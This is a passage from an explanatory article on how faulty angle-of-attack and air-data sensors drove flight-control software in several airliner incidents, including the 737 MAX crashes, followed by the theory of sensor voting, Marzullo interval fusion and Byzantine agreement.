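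The same kind of fault had the opposite effect on Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 that took off from Bilbao in the rain on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* records that sensor 1 stuck at 4.2° about eight minutes after takeoff and sensor 2 stuck at 4.6° a minute later. The median of the three values then had to lie between 4.2° and 4.6°, whatever the third sensor measured. Pen Test Partners, a security company, writes that the aircraft's voting algorithm discarded the one valid reading.

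An angle of 4.2° is harmless at low altitude, but the protection activates at smaller angles as the Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, increases. During the climb, the activation threshold fell below the frozen reading, and the protection commanded a nose-down pitch.

With working vanes, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle and ends such a command, but here the measured angle could not change. The descent could also raise the Mach number, which lowered the threshold further and kept the command active. According to an official warning quoted in *OEB Alpha Prot*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, in the worst case even pulling the sidestick fully back cannot stop the nose from dropping.

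The crew stopped the descent after about a minute, near 27,000 ft, according to an interim report by the German investigation bureau, the BFU. To end the false protection, the pilots had to switch off two of the three air data units, according to a summary of the report by BFU (2015). This put the flight controls into alternate law and restored normal control. It worked because the computers then treated the air data as lost, a failure their designers had planned for.

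No accident followed, but the false readings alone caused the loss of control, whereas at Perpignan the crew's manoeuvre was also essential. Investigators have not reported a malfunction of the voting software in either case. The software followed its rule, which was based on the assumption that two sensors in agreement are right.

The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive on 9 December 2014, five weeks after the Lufthansa incident. Its later directive, *Navigation* (2015), required airlines to replace AoA sensors on the A318, A319, A320 and A321. Better sensors make a double blockage less likely, but replacing them does not by itself change which sensor the voting logic rejects when two are blocked.

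### A failed accelerometer back in use

The Boeing 777 has one main ADIRU, with spare components inside it. The unit contains six accelerometers, six gyroscopes and four processors, and its software decides which of them to use. An airline can keep flying with a failed component and postpone the repair.

On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines 777 was climbing through about 36,500 ft after leaving Perth when its air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) began to report large false accelerations in all three directions, including 2.3 g downwards. The ADIRU sent these readings to other systems as valid data. The aircraft pitched up to about 18° and climbed to nearly 41,500 ft, at one point rising at more than 10,000 ft per minute. Its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots, which set off the stall warning.

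The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pushed the nose down, but the autothrottle remained armed and moved the thrust levers on its own, which complicated the recovery. The crew returned to Perth and landed safely.

The ATSB's investigation, *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), reconstructed what had happened inside the unit:

1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed in an unusual way. Most failed accelerometers output zero, but this one could still produce high values. The ADIRU stopped using it.
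2. Whenever someone switched the aircraft's power off and on again, the ADIRU restarted without checking the stored record of that failure.
3. On 1 August 2005, accelerometer 6 failed. The software excluded it, but brought accelerometer 5 back into the calculation for the flight controls.

Groundspeed and position, which the same unit calculates from accelerations, remained correct throughout. The unit therefore still had good acceleration data, and the error affected only the set of sensors it used for flight control.

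This was an ordinary software defect. The design called for the unit to use only data from working sensors, but the program did not. The error had existed since the original certification. Other functions suppressed its effect in version 3 of the software, until a revision released in December 1998 exposed it again. The certification tests never combined a high-output failure, a restart and a second failure. In four other ADIRUs, two accelerometers had failed without causing trouble, presumably because none of those accelerometers produced such high values.

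Unlike on the Qantas flight, the software broke a rule that was already part of the design. An attempt to prove that the program followed this rule should therefore have failed and revealed the error, but only if the model included restarts. A proof that assumed six healthy accelerometers at the start and covered a single uninterrupted flight would have succeeded.

The primary flight computer compared the ADIRU's accelerations with those from a separate backup unit and selected a middle value. According to the ATSB, this prevented a more severe upset. Boeing had included the comparison to moderate false outputs from the ADIRU, and kept it even after analysis and testing indicated that such outputs could not occur.

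By the end of August 2005, the US Federal Aviation Administration had ordered all 777 operators to go back to version 3. The manufacturer corrected the error in version 8, and this time the tests included several component failures followed by a restart. In 2006, Boeing added a checklist for unreliable airspeed to the 777's handbook. Boeing's other aircraft already had one, but the 777 did not because the ADIRU's redundancy was supposed to prevent such malfunctions.

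### Rejected airspeeds and a handover to the crew

On Air France 447, the computers detected that their data were unreliable and stopped using them. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals obstructed the pitot probes that supplied its airspeed data. The BEA's presentation of its final report, *Accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus A330-203* (2012), begins the accident sequence with the resulting disagreement between the measured speeds.

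SKYbrary's *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009* reports that the speed display was wrong for 29 seconds on the captain's side, 54 seconds on the standby instrument and up to 61 seconds on the first officer's side. As at Perpignan, a single cause had affected several sensors, but here the sensors disagreed, so the computers could detect the problem.

The flight-control system reacted as designed, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. It rejected the air data, disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle, and switched to alternate law. It did not send a false command to the elevators. The captain had left the cockpit before the sequence began, and the two copilots now had to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings or the usual stall protection.

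The BEA found that the pilots' control inputs destabilised the flight path and that they did not connect the loss of airspeed with the procedure for it. They also recognised too late that the aircraft had left its flight path. It stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The iced probes started this sequence, but all the speed displays were working again after about a minute, so the sensor fault was only one contributing factor.

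In assume-guarantee terms, the assumption A behind the stall protection included valid air data, and the computers correctly withdrew the protection when A failed. That was safer than acting on a false speed, but the flight's safety then depended on another assumption, that a surprised crew would diagnose the problem and hold the aircraft steady. Nobody had proved that assumption, and it would be difficult to express as a bound like ε.

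News Tribune reports that aircraft makers had known for years about problems with certain types of pitot probe, and that airlines had to replace those probes after the accident. Other A330s had already encountered the same kind of icing in similar conditions. The final report also lists crew training at Air France among the later changes.

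## How one angle-of-attack reading drove the 737 MAX flight controls

On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, a flight-control computer kept acting on a false angle-of-attack (AoA) reading until the aircraft crashed, whereas the computers on Air France 447 stopped using airspeeds that disagreed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed south-east of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both accidents, MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly moved the horizontal stabiliser nose-down in response to readings from a single AoA vane.

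As far as investigators have reported, the MCAS software met its requirements, but those requirements rested on a false assumption. No formal proof of MCAS is known, so the accidents are not a case of a proof being refuted.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at the tail. Its angle sets the aircraft's trim, the balance at which it flies without the pilot pushing or pulling on the control column. The column moves the elevators, which are hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser. On the 737, the stabiliser pivots through about 17 degrees, and a cockpit scale shows its position in units of one degree. Lower numbers mean more nose-down trim, and zero is the nose-down limit.

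A pilot who pulls an aircraft towards a stall should feel the column getting steadily heavier. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, their casings generate lift that tends to push the nose up and lighten the column. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) links MCAS to such configuration changes. MCAS restores the missing force by moving the stabiliser nose-down. It was meant for unusual manoeuvres at a high angle of attack with the flaps retracted, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash.

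### From the vane to the stabiliser

The MAX has two AoA sensors, one on each side of the nose. On the aircraft as Boeing first delivered it, the signal took this route:

1. The vane turns with the airflow, and two electrical devices called resolvers independently measure its rotation.
2. One resolver feeds the ADIRU on that side, which corrects the angle and passes it to the flight-control computer on the same side. The other resolver feeds a computer that operates the stall warning.
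3. Both flight-control computers contain MCAS, but only the master computer runs it. The left computer is master when the aircraft powers up, and the two then alternate from flight to flight.
4. If the measured angle exceeds a threshold that depends on the Mach number, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, the master computer commands nose-down trim.

Two resolvers give no protection against a miscalibrated vane, because both measure the same rotation. The computers also monitor the resolver circuits, but this catches only electrical faults, and a vane can read 21 degrees too high while its circuits work normally.

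MCAS used only the angle-of-attack vane on the same side as the flight control computer in control for that flight. A faulty left vane could therefore move the stabiliser only when the left computer was in control. On other flights, the same fault would have set off the captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the column to warn of a stall, but not MCAS.

The ADIRU also uses the angle of attack to compute airspeed and altitude, so one bad vane could make three kinds of cockpit reading disagree. The two that pilots see most easily, airspeed and altitude, do not identify the vane as the cause.

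### How far each activation moved the trim

According to widely published accounts, the original design let MCAS move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees per activation, and Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees when it extended the function to lower speeds. Data from the Lion Air flight recorder fit the higher figure. Just after the flaps came up, automatic trim ran for about 10 seconds and moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units, a change almost four times the original limit. A later activation moved it from 3.4 to 1.3 units in 8 seconds, so the rate both times was about a quarter of a degree per second.

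Pilots can trim the other way with switches on the control wheel. On the same flight, 8 seconds of nose-up trimming moved the stabiliser from 4.67 to 6.27 units, a rate of 0.2 degrees per second. To return the stabiliser to its starting position, a pilot had to hold the switch for longer than MCAS had run.

The rule for resetting MCAS made this worse. After a real high-angle manoeuvre, the measured angle drops and MCAS moves the stabiliser back. If the pilot uses the trim switches, MCAS stops and resets, then activates again five seconds later if the measured angle is still high. KNKT writes that Boeing based this rule on the assumption that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim. But the FAA (2020) notes that any use of the switches, however brief, triggered the reset.

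The table shows what happens if the measured angle stays high. It assumes a starting trim of 6.0 units, activations of 2.5 degrees at 0.25 degrees per second, and pilot trimming at 0.2 degrees per second. In reality, the size of each command varied with the measured angle and the Mach number.

| Nose-up trimming after each activation | Trim after 1st | After 2nd | After 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | No further activation | No further activation |
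| 1 second | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0 (limit) |
| 5 seconds | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 12.5 seconds | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

MCAS would activate once if the pilot did nothing, but if the pilot tapped the trim switch for a second after each activation, the stabilizer would reach full nose-down trim in about 38 seconds. Three full activations without effective correction between them are enough to use up all the available travel.

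Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS either. On other 737s, pulling back cuts off nose-down trim, but Boeing had to suspend this protection while MCAS was active because MCAS is supposed to work while the pilot is pulling. The crew could still cut power to the stabiliser motor with two switches on the centre console and then trim with a hand-turned wheel.

### The replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft

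The trouble on the Lion Air aircraft began with a different sensor. On 9 October 2018, the aircraft's maintenance system recorded that the left AoA signal was out of range, and on several flights from 26 October, the captain's display showed warning flags in place of the speed and altitude. Tests after the accident found an intermittent break in one resolver's wiring at temperatures below about 60°C. An engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the sensor on 28 October.

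The replacement had come off another 737 in 2017. Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, had fitted it with a new vane and calibrated it. KNKT found that a calibration error had given the sensor a bias of 21 degrees. The aircraft's electronics could detect the fault in the sensor removed in Denpasar, but they could not detect this bias.

A test after installation should have revealed the bias. The recommended test fixture was not available in Denpasar, so the engineer used an approved alternative, which is to move the vane to its upper, middle and lower positions and check the angle shown by the stall-warning computer. The engineer did not write down the readings. Photographs later offered as evidence of the test showed a different aircraft, and KNKT could not establish that anyone had done the test properly.

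The aircraft flew to Jakarta that evening, and the stick shaker started at take-off. The captain handed control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and decided his own were wrong. The aircraft failed to climb properly three times. The first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that they were diving. The captain switched off the electric trim. When he switched it on again, the nose dropped, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight, which lasted about an hour and a half.

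In the maintenance log, the captain reported disagreements in airspeed and altitude and a warning light for the control-feel system. He did not mention the stick shaker or the trim switches. An engineer in Jakarta flushed the left pitot and static pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft. KNKT found that the troubleshooting procedures for airspeed and altitude disagreements could not have solved the problem, because neither included a check of the AoA value.

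### The alert that most airlines did not have

An AOA DISAGREE message should have appeared on the pilots' displays when the two vanes differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. KNKT believes the evening crew would most likely have reported it. The troubleshooting procedure for that message includes comparing the AoA values, which would have exposed the bias.

Boeing had specified the alert for every MAX, but a subcontractor's software showed it only on aircraft with an optional AoA gauge. About 20 per cent of airlines had chosen the gauge, and Lion Air was not among them. Boeing noticed the discrepancy in 2017, within months of the first deliveries, judged that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in a 2020 software update.

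The display program did not meet its requirement, which is an ordinary software error, and an attempt to prove that it did would have failed. Attempting that proof might therefore have helped to prevent the Lion Air accident, although investigators found no comparable mismatch between MCAS and its requirements.

### Lion Air flight 610

The aircraft took off from Jakarta early the next morning with the same sensor. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway and ran for most of the flight. Within seconds, the captain's airspeed read 164 knots and the first officer's 173. Soon after, their altimeters read 340 and 570 ft.

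MCAS cannot activate with the flaps extended. When the crew retracted them, the stabiliser moved nose-down for about 10 seconds, and the captain had the first officer extend them again. The flaps stayed extended for about two and a half minutes before the crew retracted them again. The voice recorder captured no discussion of this second retraction, after which the activations resumed.

KNKT's timeline lists 21 activations over about the next five minutes. One of the pilots, usually the captain, countered each activation with nose-up trim, and the trim recorded after these corrections was between 4.5 and 6.3 units. Meanwhile, the first officer looked for, found and read the unreliable-airspeed checklist while answering air traffic control. Neither pilot identified the problem as a runaway stabiliser, for which the remedy was the pair of switches the previous crew had used.

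The captain then asked the first officer to take the controls. The table gives the last minute of the flight.

| Time before recording ended | Nose-down trim ran for | Trim reached | First officer's nose-up trim | Pull on column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 s | 8 s | 3.4 | 1 s | Not stated |
| 39 s | 3 s | 2.9 | 1 s, then 4 s | 65 lb |
| 27 s | 8 s | 1.3 | 2 s | 82 lb |
| 11 s | 4 s | 0.3 | 2 s | 93 lb |

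The first officer trimmed nose-up for 10 seconds in total, while MCAS trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds at a faster rate. Each of his short corrections also reset MCAS. By the end he was pulling with 93 lb of force and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 ft per minute. MCAS had just activated again when the recording stopped.

The captain had been doing much better with longer trim corrections, but the recordings contain no sign that he told the first officer how much trim the aircraft needed. He may not have realised this himself. KNKT reports that neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned MCAS.

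### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Less than five months later, the crew of flight 302 reported a flight-control problem soon after leaving Addis Ababa, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. Published accounts of the recorder data put the false AoA reading at about 75 degrees, far beyond what an airliner reaches in a normal climb. According to the same accounts, the crew cut off the electric trim but could not move the trim wheel by hand. They later turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again.

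Investigators agree that MCAS acted on a false reading, but they disagree about much else, including why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian bureau's (EAIB) *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), as AIN (2023) summarises it, concludes that electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production caused the sensor's heater to fail, and the sensor then gave false values. The NTSB believes that the sensor's vane broke off when it hit an object, most likely a bird.

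The physical evidence leaves the cause of the sensor failure uncertain. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. safety experts dispute aspects of Ethiopia 737-MAX air crash findings* reports that the Ethiopian team found no trace of a bird strike, such as a dead bird near the flight path. The NTSB replied that nobody had recovered the sensor and that the two sides had only partly searched the area, a week after the accident. A heater fault does not settle the cause, since a vane that breaks off would probably damage its heater circuit too.

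The cause of the faulty reading made no difference to the flight-control computer, because a bird strike and a failed heater could produce the same number. The cause matters more for prevention, because airlines could find and repair an electrical defect, but building better vanes would not stop birds from hitting them.

The bodies also disagree about whether the pilots could have saved the aircraft. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian finding that the MCAS activation was "unrecoverable". According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB accepts that MCAS was part of the accident sequence but argues that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The NTSB also calls the Ethiopian criticism of missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months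 before the crash.

Both views of the recovery could be right about different moments. The previous Lion Air crew showed that cutting off the trim early could work. Recovery becomes much harder once the stabiliser is far out of position and the aircraft is flying fast.

In an unusually public dispute, the NTSB (2022) released its comments itself after the EAIB left them out of the final report. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* says the French BEA joined the NTSB in complaining that the report ignored or suppressed information from the recorders. Aviation Week accepts that design and certification mistakes created the conditions for the accident, but faults the report for not examining the crew's performance.

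### How one sensor passed the safety assessment

Before building a system, engineers do a functional hazard assessment, rating how severe the effects would be if each function failed. Under the definitions KNKT cites, a "catastrophic" failure prevents continued safe flight and landing. A "hazardous" failure increases the crew's workload so much that they can't be relied on to do their tasks accurately or completely. A "major" failure significantly reduces safety margins or increases workload.

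By most published accounts, Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure. Regulators can accept a single fault as the cause of a major failure, though not of a catastrophic one, so this rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single vane.

The ratings differ largely in what the crew can still do, so this one depended on an assumption about pilots. Boeing expected them to notice the unwanted trim, usually within about three seconds by the common account, to trim it out, and to treat it as a runaway stabiliser if it continued. FlightGlobal reports that Boeing initially defended the design by saying that pilots could disable MCAS with the established runaway-stabiliser procedure.

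A three-second response would have limited the trim movement to about 0.75 degrees. The first activation on flight 610 ran for about 10 seconds. The captain interrupted later ones after 1 to 7 seconds, often close to the assumed three, but he had to do so 21 times with the stick shaker running and the instruments disagreeing. Assessing an unexpected trim movement on its own leaves out both the repetition and the other alarms. The same failure caused those alarms, and they pointed the crew towards an airspeed problem.

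Boeing's safety argument allowed for a wrong vane reading by relying on the crew to correct for it, much like the argument for the radio altimeter on the Turkish Airlines 737. Stated roughly as an assume-guarantee claim, the argument was that the aircraft stays controllable if either the measured angle is close to the true one or the pilots fully correct every unwanted activation. Neither condition held on either accident flight.

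As with the Qantas A330, formal verification would have helped only with the right requirement. Suppose the requirement was that MCAS commands nose-down trim whenever the measured angle of attack exceeds the threshold with the flaps up and the autopilot off. A proof of this open-loop property would have succeeded, and the property would have held throughout both accidents.

A more useful requirement would have been that no sequence of angle-of-attack values and trim-switch presses lets MCAS move the stabiliser beyond what the pilot can counteract with the elevators. A verifier would have found a counterexample quickly, since a constantly high reading and a few taps on the switch are enough. But an engineer would have had to think of that requirement, and someone who had thought of it might have fixed the design without a proof.

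### Sensor, crew, oversight or requirement

KNKT's report contains 89 findings, and Bellamy (2019) groups the causes as a misaligned sensor, poor pilot reporting and training, and a breakdown in certification oversight. *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (Karmini and Mason, 2019) also reports a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. All of these contributed, but some explain more of the crash than others.

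Of the factors in the two crashes, the sensor fault explains the least. The Lion Air vane was badly calibrated and the Ethiopian one suffered either a collision or an electrical failure, yet MCAS responded in the same way. False stall warnings were also not new. Boeing's records contain 27 reports of the stick shaker activating during or shortly after take-off on 737s between 2001 and 2018, about three every two years, and the crew turned back in 18 of those cases. On models without MCAS, a bad vane could cause false warnings, but MCAS was not there to move the stabiliser in response.

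The pilots' actions clearly mattered, because the evening crew landed safely with the same sensor and the same software, which supports the NTSB's position on procedures. But the evening crew had a third pilot watching, and KNKT thinks the captain probably knew about the recent sensor replacement. The crew also departed from the procedure by switching the trim back on, and the nose dropped again. Because the safe landing depended so much on luck, the aircraft was not well protected against the failure of one vane.

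FAA oversight helps explain why nobody corrected the design before it entered service. The agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020) summarises a report that criticised this arrangement and concluded that schedule, cost and production pressures at Boeing further compromised safety. The hazard rating probably also played a part, because FAA staff can examine only a small fraction of a project and concentrate on what looks most critical.

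The requirement is the strongest explanation, because it let one reading command large stabiliser movements any number of times. It was the same on all three flights, and changing it would probably have prevented both accidents even with the same vanes and crews. The FAA's later criterion supports this explanation by requiring that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

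### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and approved its return on 18 November 2020. Boeing's first proposals concentrated on when MCAS activates and resets. As the review continued, the FAA widened it to the whole speed trim system, of which MCAS is one part. It reports more than 60,000 hours of review, testing and evaluation by its own staff. The main changes were:

- MCAS uses both vanes and, as Boeing describes it, turns on only if they agree.
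- It activates once for each high-AoA event, and can activate again only after the measured angle has returned to a low value.
- It stops moving the stabiliser at a point that leaves the pilot enough elevator movement to control the aircraft.
- The two flight-control computers check each other's trim commands and can shut down a false one. The review had found a very unlikely computer fault that could also run the stabiliser away.
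- The AOA DISAGREE alert works on every aircraft.

Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures, and airlines had to train pilots on MCAS. The sensor's repair manual now requires a final independent check for bias, and airlines had to test both vanes on each aircraft before it flew again.

Comparing the vanes would have kept MCAS off on the Lion Air flight, where they differed by 21 degrees. It would not detect two vanes that were wrong together, like the frozen pair on the A320 near Perpignan. If both MAX vanes stuck at the same high angle, MCAS could still activate, but only once. If both swung between high and low values, it could activate repeatedly. The limit would apply in either case, and it is the more robust change because it does not assume anything about the vanes.

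### The enhanced AoA system and the newest models

Two vanes can reveal a disagreement but not which of them is wrong. The enhanced AoA system adds an angle computed from other measurements as a further check. Boeing introduced it on the MAX 10 and says it will become standard across the MAX family. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026) lists the enhanced AoA system among the improvements the FAA required before certification.

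The FAA (2026) had already certified the smaller MAX 7 on 3 August, after requiring updates to its flight-control software and crew-alerting system and a redesign of its engine anti-ice system. Congress had set a deadline in 2022 for certifying both models before a new standard for cockpit alerts took effect. Shepardson and Catchpole report in *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker* that Congress later waived that requirement.

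The MAX 10 approval triggered deadlines for the rest of the fleet. According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, newly certificated 737s must have the enhanced AoA and alerting protections from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft must have them by October 2029. The changes include a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, which would have removed one of the distractions on flight 610. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft by the end of September 2026, and many of them will keep relying on a comparison between two vanes until the retrofit is complete.

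## How voting and interval fusion bound the effect of faulty sensors

A computer with three or more sensors can often keep producing a usable value while one of them is faulty, unlike a 737 MAX computer comparing two vanes. Combining several measurements of one quantity into a single value or interval is called sensor fusion, and several theorems limit how far faulty sensors can shift the result. These theorems assume that at most f of the n sensors are wrong, without requiring any particular sensor to be right, and most of them hold no matter what a faulty sensor reports.

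### The middle of three values

The simplest method, mid-value selection, sorts three readings and uses the middle one. Suppose two sensors are good and read a and b, with a ≤ b, while the third reads an arbitrary value c.

- If c is below a, the middle value is a.
- If c is between a and b, the middle value is c.
- If c is above b, the middle value is b.

In every case the output x̂ lies between a and b. If both good readings are within ε of the true value x, then so is the output, which gives the bound |x̂ − x| ≤ ε that a controller's proof may need. An average does not guarantee this bound. For example, readings of 5.0°, 5.2° and 50.6° have a median of 5.2° but an average of about 20.3°.

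The same argument works for 2f + 1 sensors when at most f are faulty. The median has f readings on each side, and at least f + 1 readings are good, so the good ones cannot all lie on one side.

Two faults among three sensors defeat the median only if both errors are in the same direction. If one sensor reads far too high and another far too low, the good reading is still in the middle. On two Airbus flights, vanes froze at nearly the same angle, which was therefore a particularly harmful combination of faults. *Reconfiguring redundancy management*, a patent on choosing among redundant accelerometers and gyroscopes, warns that a selection rule can pick a failed sensor's signal as the correct one.

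### Deciding which sensor has failed

A voter that runs for hours should also exclude sensors that have failed permanently, so that they and any sensors that fail later cannot together outvote the good ones. In *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection*, AP, Babu and John (2025) built a voter for avionics that does this and proved its properties with the theorem prover Rocq.

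In this model, a working sensor reads within δ of the true value. Two working sensors can therefore differ by up to 2δ, so only a larger difference between two sensors proves that at least one is faulty. Take δ = 1 and suppose that one sensor reads 13 while all the others read 11. If the true value is 12, every sensor is working. If it is 10, the sensor reading 13 is off by 3 and is faulty. The readings are the same in both cases, so no voter can determine from them whether that sensor is faulty.

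A sensor that the voter marks as faulty is guaranteed to be off by more than δ, and one that it clears is guaranteed to be off by at most 3δ. To classify every sensor, the voter needs at least 2m + 1 apparently healthy sensors, up to m of which may have unreported faults. For example, if up to two of four sensors may be faulty, and two read 5 while the other two read 20, the voter cannot tell which pair is right. If the voter cannot identify any sensor as good, it can repeat its last output for a limited time in case the fault clears.

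The proof covers every transition from one cycle to the next, including the end of such a hold, where the algorithm on Qantas 72 went wrong. But it assumes that in any cycle, among the sensors that have not already failed permanently, no more than a fixed number chosen by the designer are faulty. AP and colleagues call this the simultaneous fault hypothesis.

### Marzullo's fusion interval

A single number does not show how precise a sensor is, so in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, Marzullo (1990) has each sensor report an interval that should contain the true value. For n sensors, of which at most f are faulty, the algorithm outputs the interval [l, h], where l and h are the smallest and largest values that lie in at least n − f of the reported intervals.

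Suppose four sensors report [3, 5], [4, 6], [4.5, 5.5] and [20, 22], and f = 1. A value must then lie in at least three intervals. The program sorts the endpoints and scans them from left to right, adding 1 to a count where an interval begins and subtracting 1 after it ends.

| Endpoint | Event | Intervals covering the values just above it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | First interval begins | 1 |
| 4 | Second begins | 2 |
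| 4.5 | Third begins | 3 |
| 5 | First ends | 2 |
| 5.5 | Third ends | 1 |
| 6 | Second ends | 0 |
| 20 | Fourth begins | 1 |
| 22 | Fourth ends | 0 |

The count reaches three only between 4.5 and 5, so the output is [4.5, 5], which is narrower than any of the four inputs. The fourth sensor's interval, [20, 22], does not overlap the output, so the program can also mark that sensor as faulty.

The containment theorem states that if at most f sensors are wrong, the output contains the true value. In that case, at least n − f sensors are right and their intervals all contain the true value, so it cannot be below l or above h.

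Rushby (2002) checked this argument with the theorem prover PVS in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*. His formal version includes an axiom that at most f sensors are faulty. PVS verifies what follows from that axiom, but it cannot verify that the axiom holds for a real set of sensors.

A designer can choose a larger f, but this widens the output. For the same four readings, f = 2 gives [4, 5.5] and f = 3 gives [3, 22]. With f = 0, the output is empty because no value lies in all four intervals. An empty output proves that more than f sensors are wrong, but more than f can also be wrong when the output is not empty.

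For example, suppose the true value is 12. One good sensor reports [11, 13], while two frozen sensors report [3, 5] and [3.5, 5.5]. With f = 1, a value must lie in at least two of the three intervals, so the output is [3.5, 5]. This interval is narrow, which makes it look precise, but it is far from the true value. The fault check then marks the only good sensor as faulty. The theorem still holds because it assumes at most one faulty sensor, and here there are two.

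### From an interval to a command

A controller written for exact values needs a rule for acting on intervals. Marzullo shows that the right rule depends on which mistake is more dangerous. If the program must open a reaction vessel's valve above a certain pressure, it should do so when any value in the interval is above the limit. If it must inject a catalyst only above a minimum pressure, it should wait until every value in the interval is above that minimum.

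The car from the earlier example, which needs 40 m to stop, should similarly brake when the fused interval includes any distance of 40 m or less. A very wide interval makes it brake far too early, so a useful guarantee must also limit the interval's width.

Marzullo proves two such limits.

- If f is below n/2, the output is no wider than the interval of some sensor, though that sensor may be faulty.
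- If f is below n/3, the output is no wider than the interval of some correct sensor.

A faulty sensor that reports too wide an interval can widen the fused output when there are too few correct sensors. Suppose the true value is 5, correct sensors report intervals of width 1, and a faulty sensor reports [4, 6]. If two correct sensors report [4, 5] and [5, 6], and the fusion tolerates one fault (f = 1), the output is [4, 6], as wide as the faulty interval. Adding a third correct sensor that reports [4.5, 5.5] narrows the output to [4.5, 5.5]. Keeping the output no wider than a correct sensor's interval therefore takes four sensors to tolerate one arbitrary fault and seven to tolerate two.

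The published version of the second limit is more specific and appears to contain an error, which Rushby repeats. In that version, the output is at most as wide as the (f + 1)th narrowest interval from a correct sensor. Suppose f = 1, the true value is 0, and four correct sensors report [−1, 0], [0, 1], [−1, 1] and [−10, 10]. The output is [−1, 1], which has width 2, but the second narrowest interval has width 1. The proof supports using the (2f + 1)th narrowest interval, which has width 2 here, so the limit as stated in the list still holds.

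If at least half the sensors may be wrong, the fused interval can be wider than every input interval. If every failed sensor reports its failure, the program can discard the failed ones and needs only one working sensor.

### Sudden jumps in the output

Marzullo's output can change abruptly when one reading changes slightly. Suppose the fourth sensor in the first example reports [5.51, 7.51] instead of [20, 22]. The output is still [4.5, 5]. If the sensor's interval moves down by 0.01 to [5.5, 7.5], the value 5.5 lies in three intervals, so the output becomes [4.5, 5.5] and its midpoint jumps from 4.75 to 5.0. Both outputs contain the true value if at most one sensor is wrong, but Rushby warns that such a jump could pass through the control laws to the actuators as a "thump".

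Schmid and Schossmaier's alternative, which Rushby also describes, avoids such jumps. Its output runs from the (f + 1)th largest lower endpoint to the (f + 1)th smallest upper endpoint. In the example, these are 4.5 and 5.5 both before and after the move, so the output does not change. Its interval always contains Marzullo's, so the containment theorem also applies. Schmid and Schossmaier also proved that no method free of such jumps can do better.

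The smoother method depends just as much on f. With the two frozen sensors and f = 1, it outputs [3.5, 5.5], which also excludes the true value of 12.

### When computers receive different readings

Safety-critical aircraft systems often run the same software on several computers so that the system keeps working if one fails. The containment theorem applies separately to each computer's set of intervals. But in a Byzantine fault, a faulty source sends different values to different computers, so their outputs may differ. AP and colleagues exclude such faults from their voter's model.

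The computers can try to agree on one value by exchanging the values they received, but three computers are not enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault. Suppose computer S sends a measured distance to computers A and B, which then tell each other what distance they received. The table shows three cases, each with a different faulty computer.

| Faulty computer | S sends to A | S sends to B | A forwards | B forwards |
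|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60 m | 60 m | 60 m | 40 m |
| S | 60 m | 40 m | 60 m | 40 m |
| A | 40 m | 40 m | 60 m | 40 m |

When B is faulty, A must use 60 m, because S is working and sent that value. A receives the same messages when S is faulty, so it uses 60 m then too. By the same reasoning, B must use 40 m when A is faulty, so it also uses 40 m when S is faulty. A and B therefore use different distances in that case. Further rounds of messages do not remove the ambiguity.

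Adding a fourth computer, C, solves the problem. S now sends its value to A, B and C, which forward what they receive to one another, and each uses the majority of its three values. If S is faulty and sends 60, 40 and 60 m, all three computers hold the same three values and use 60 m. If S works and B forwards a false value, A and C each still have two correct copies, which form a majority.

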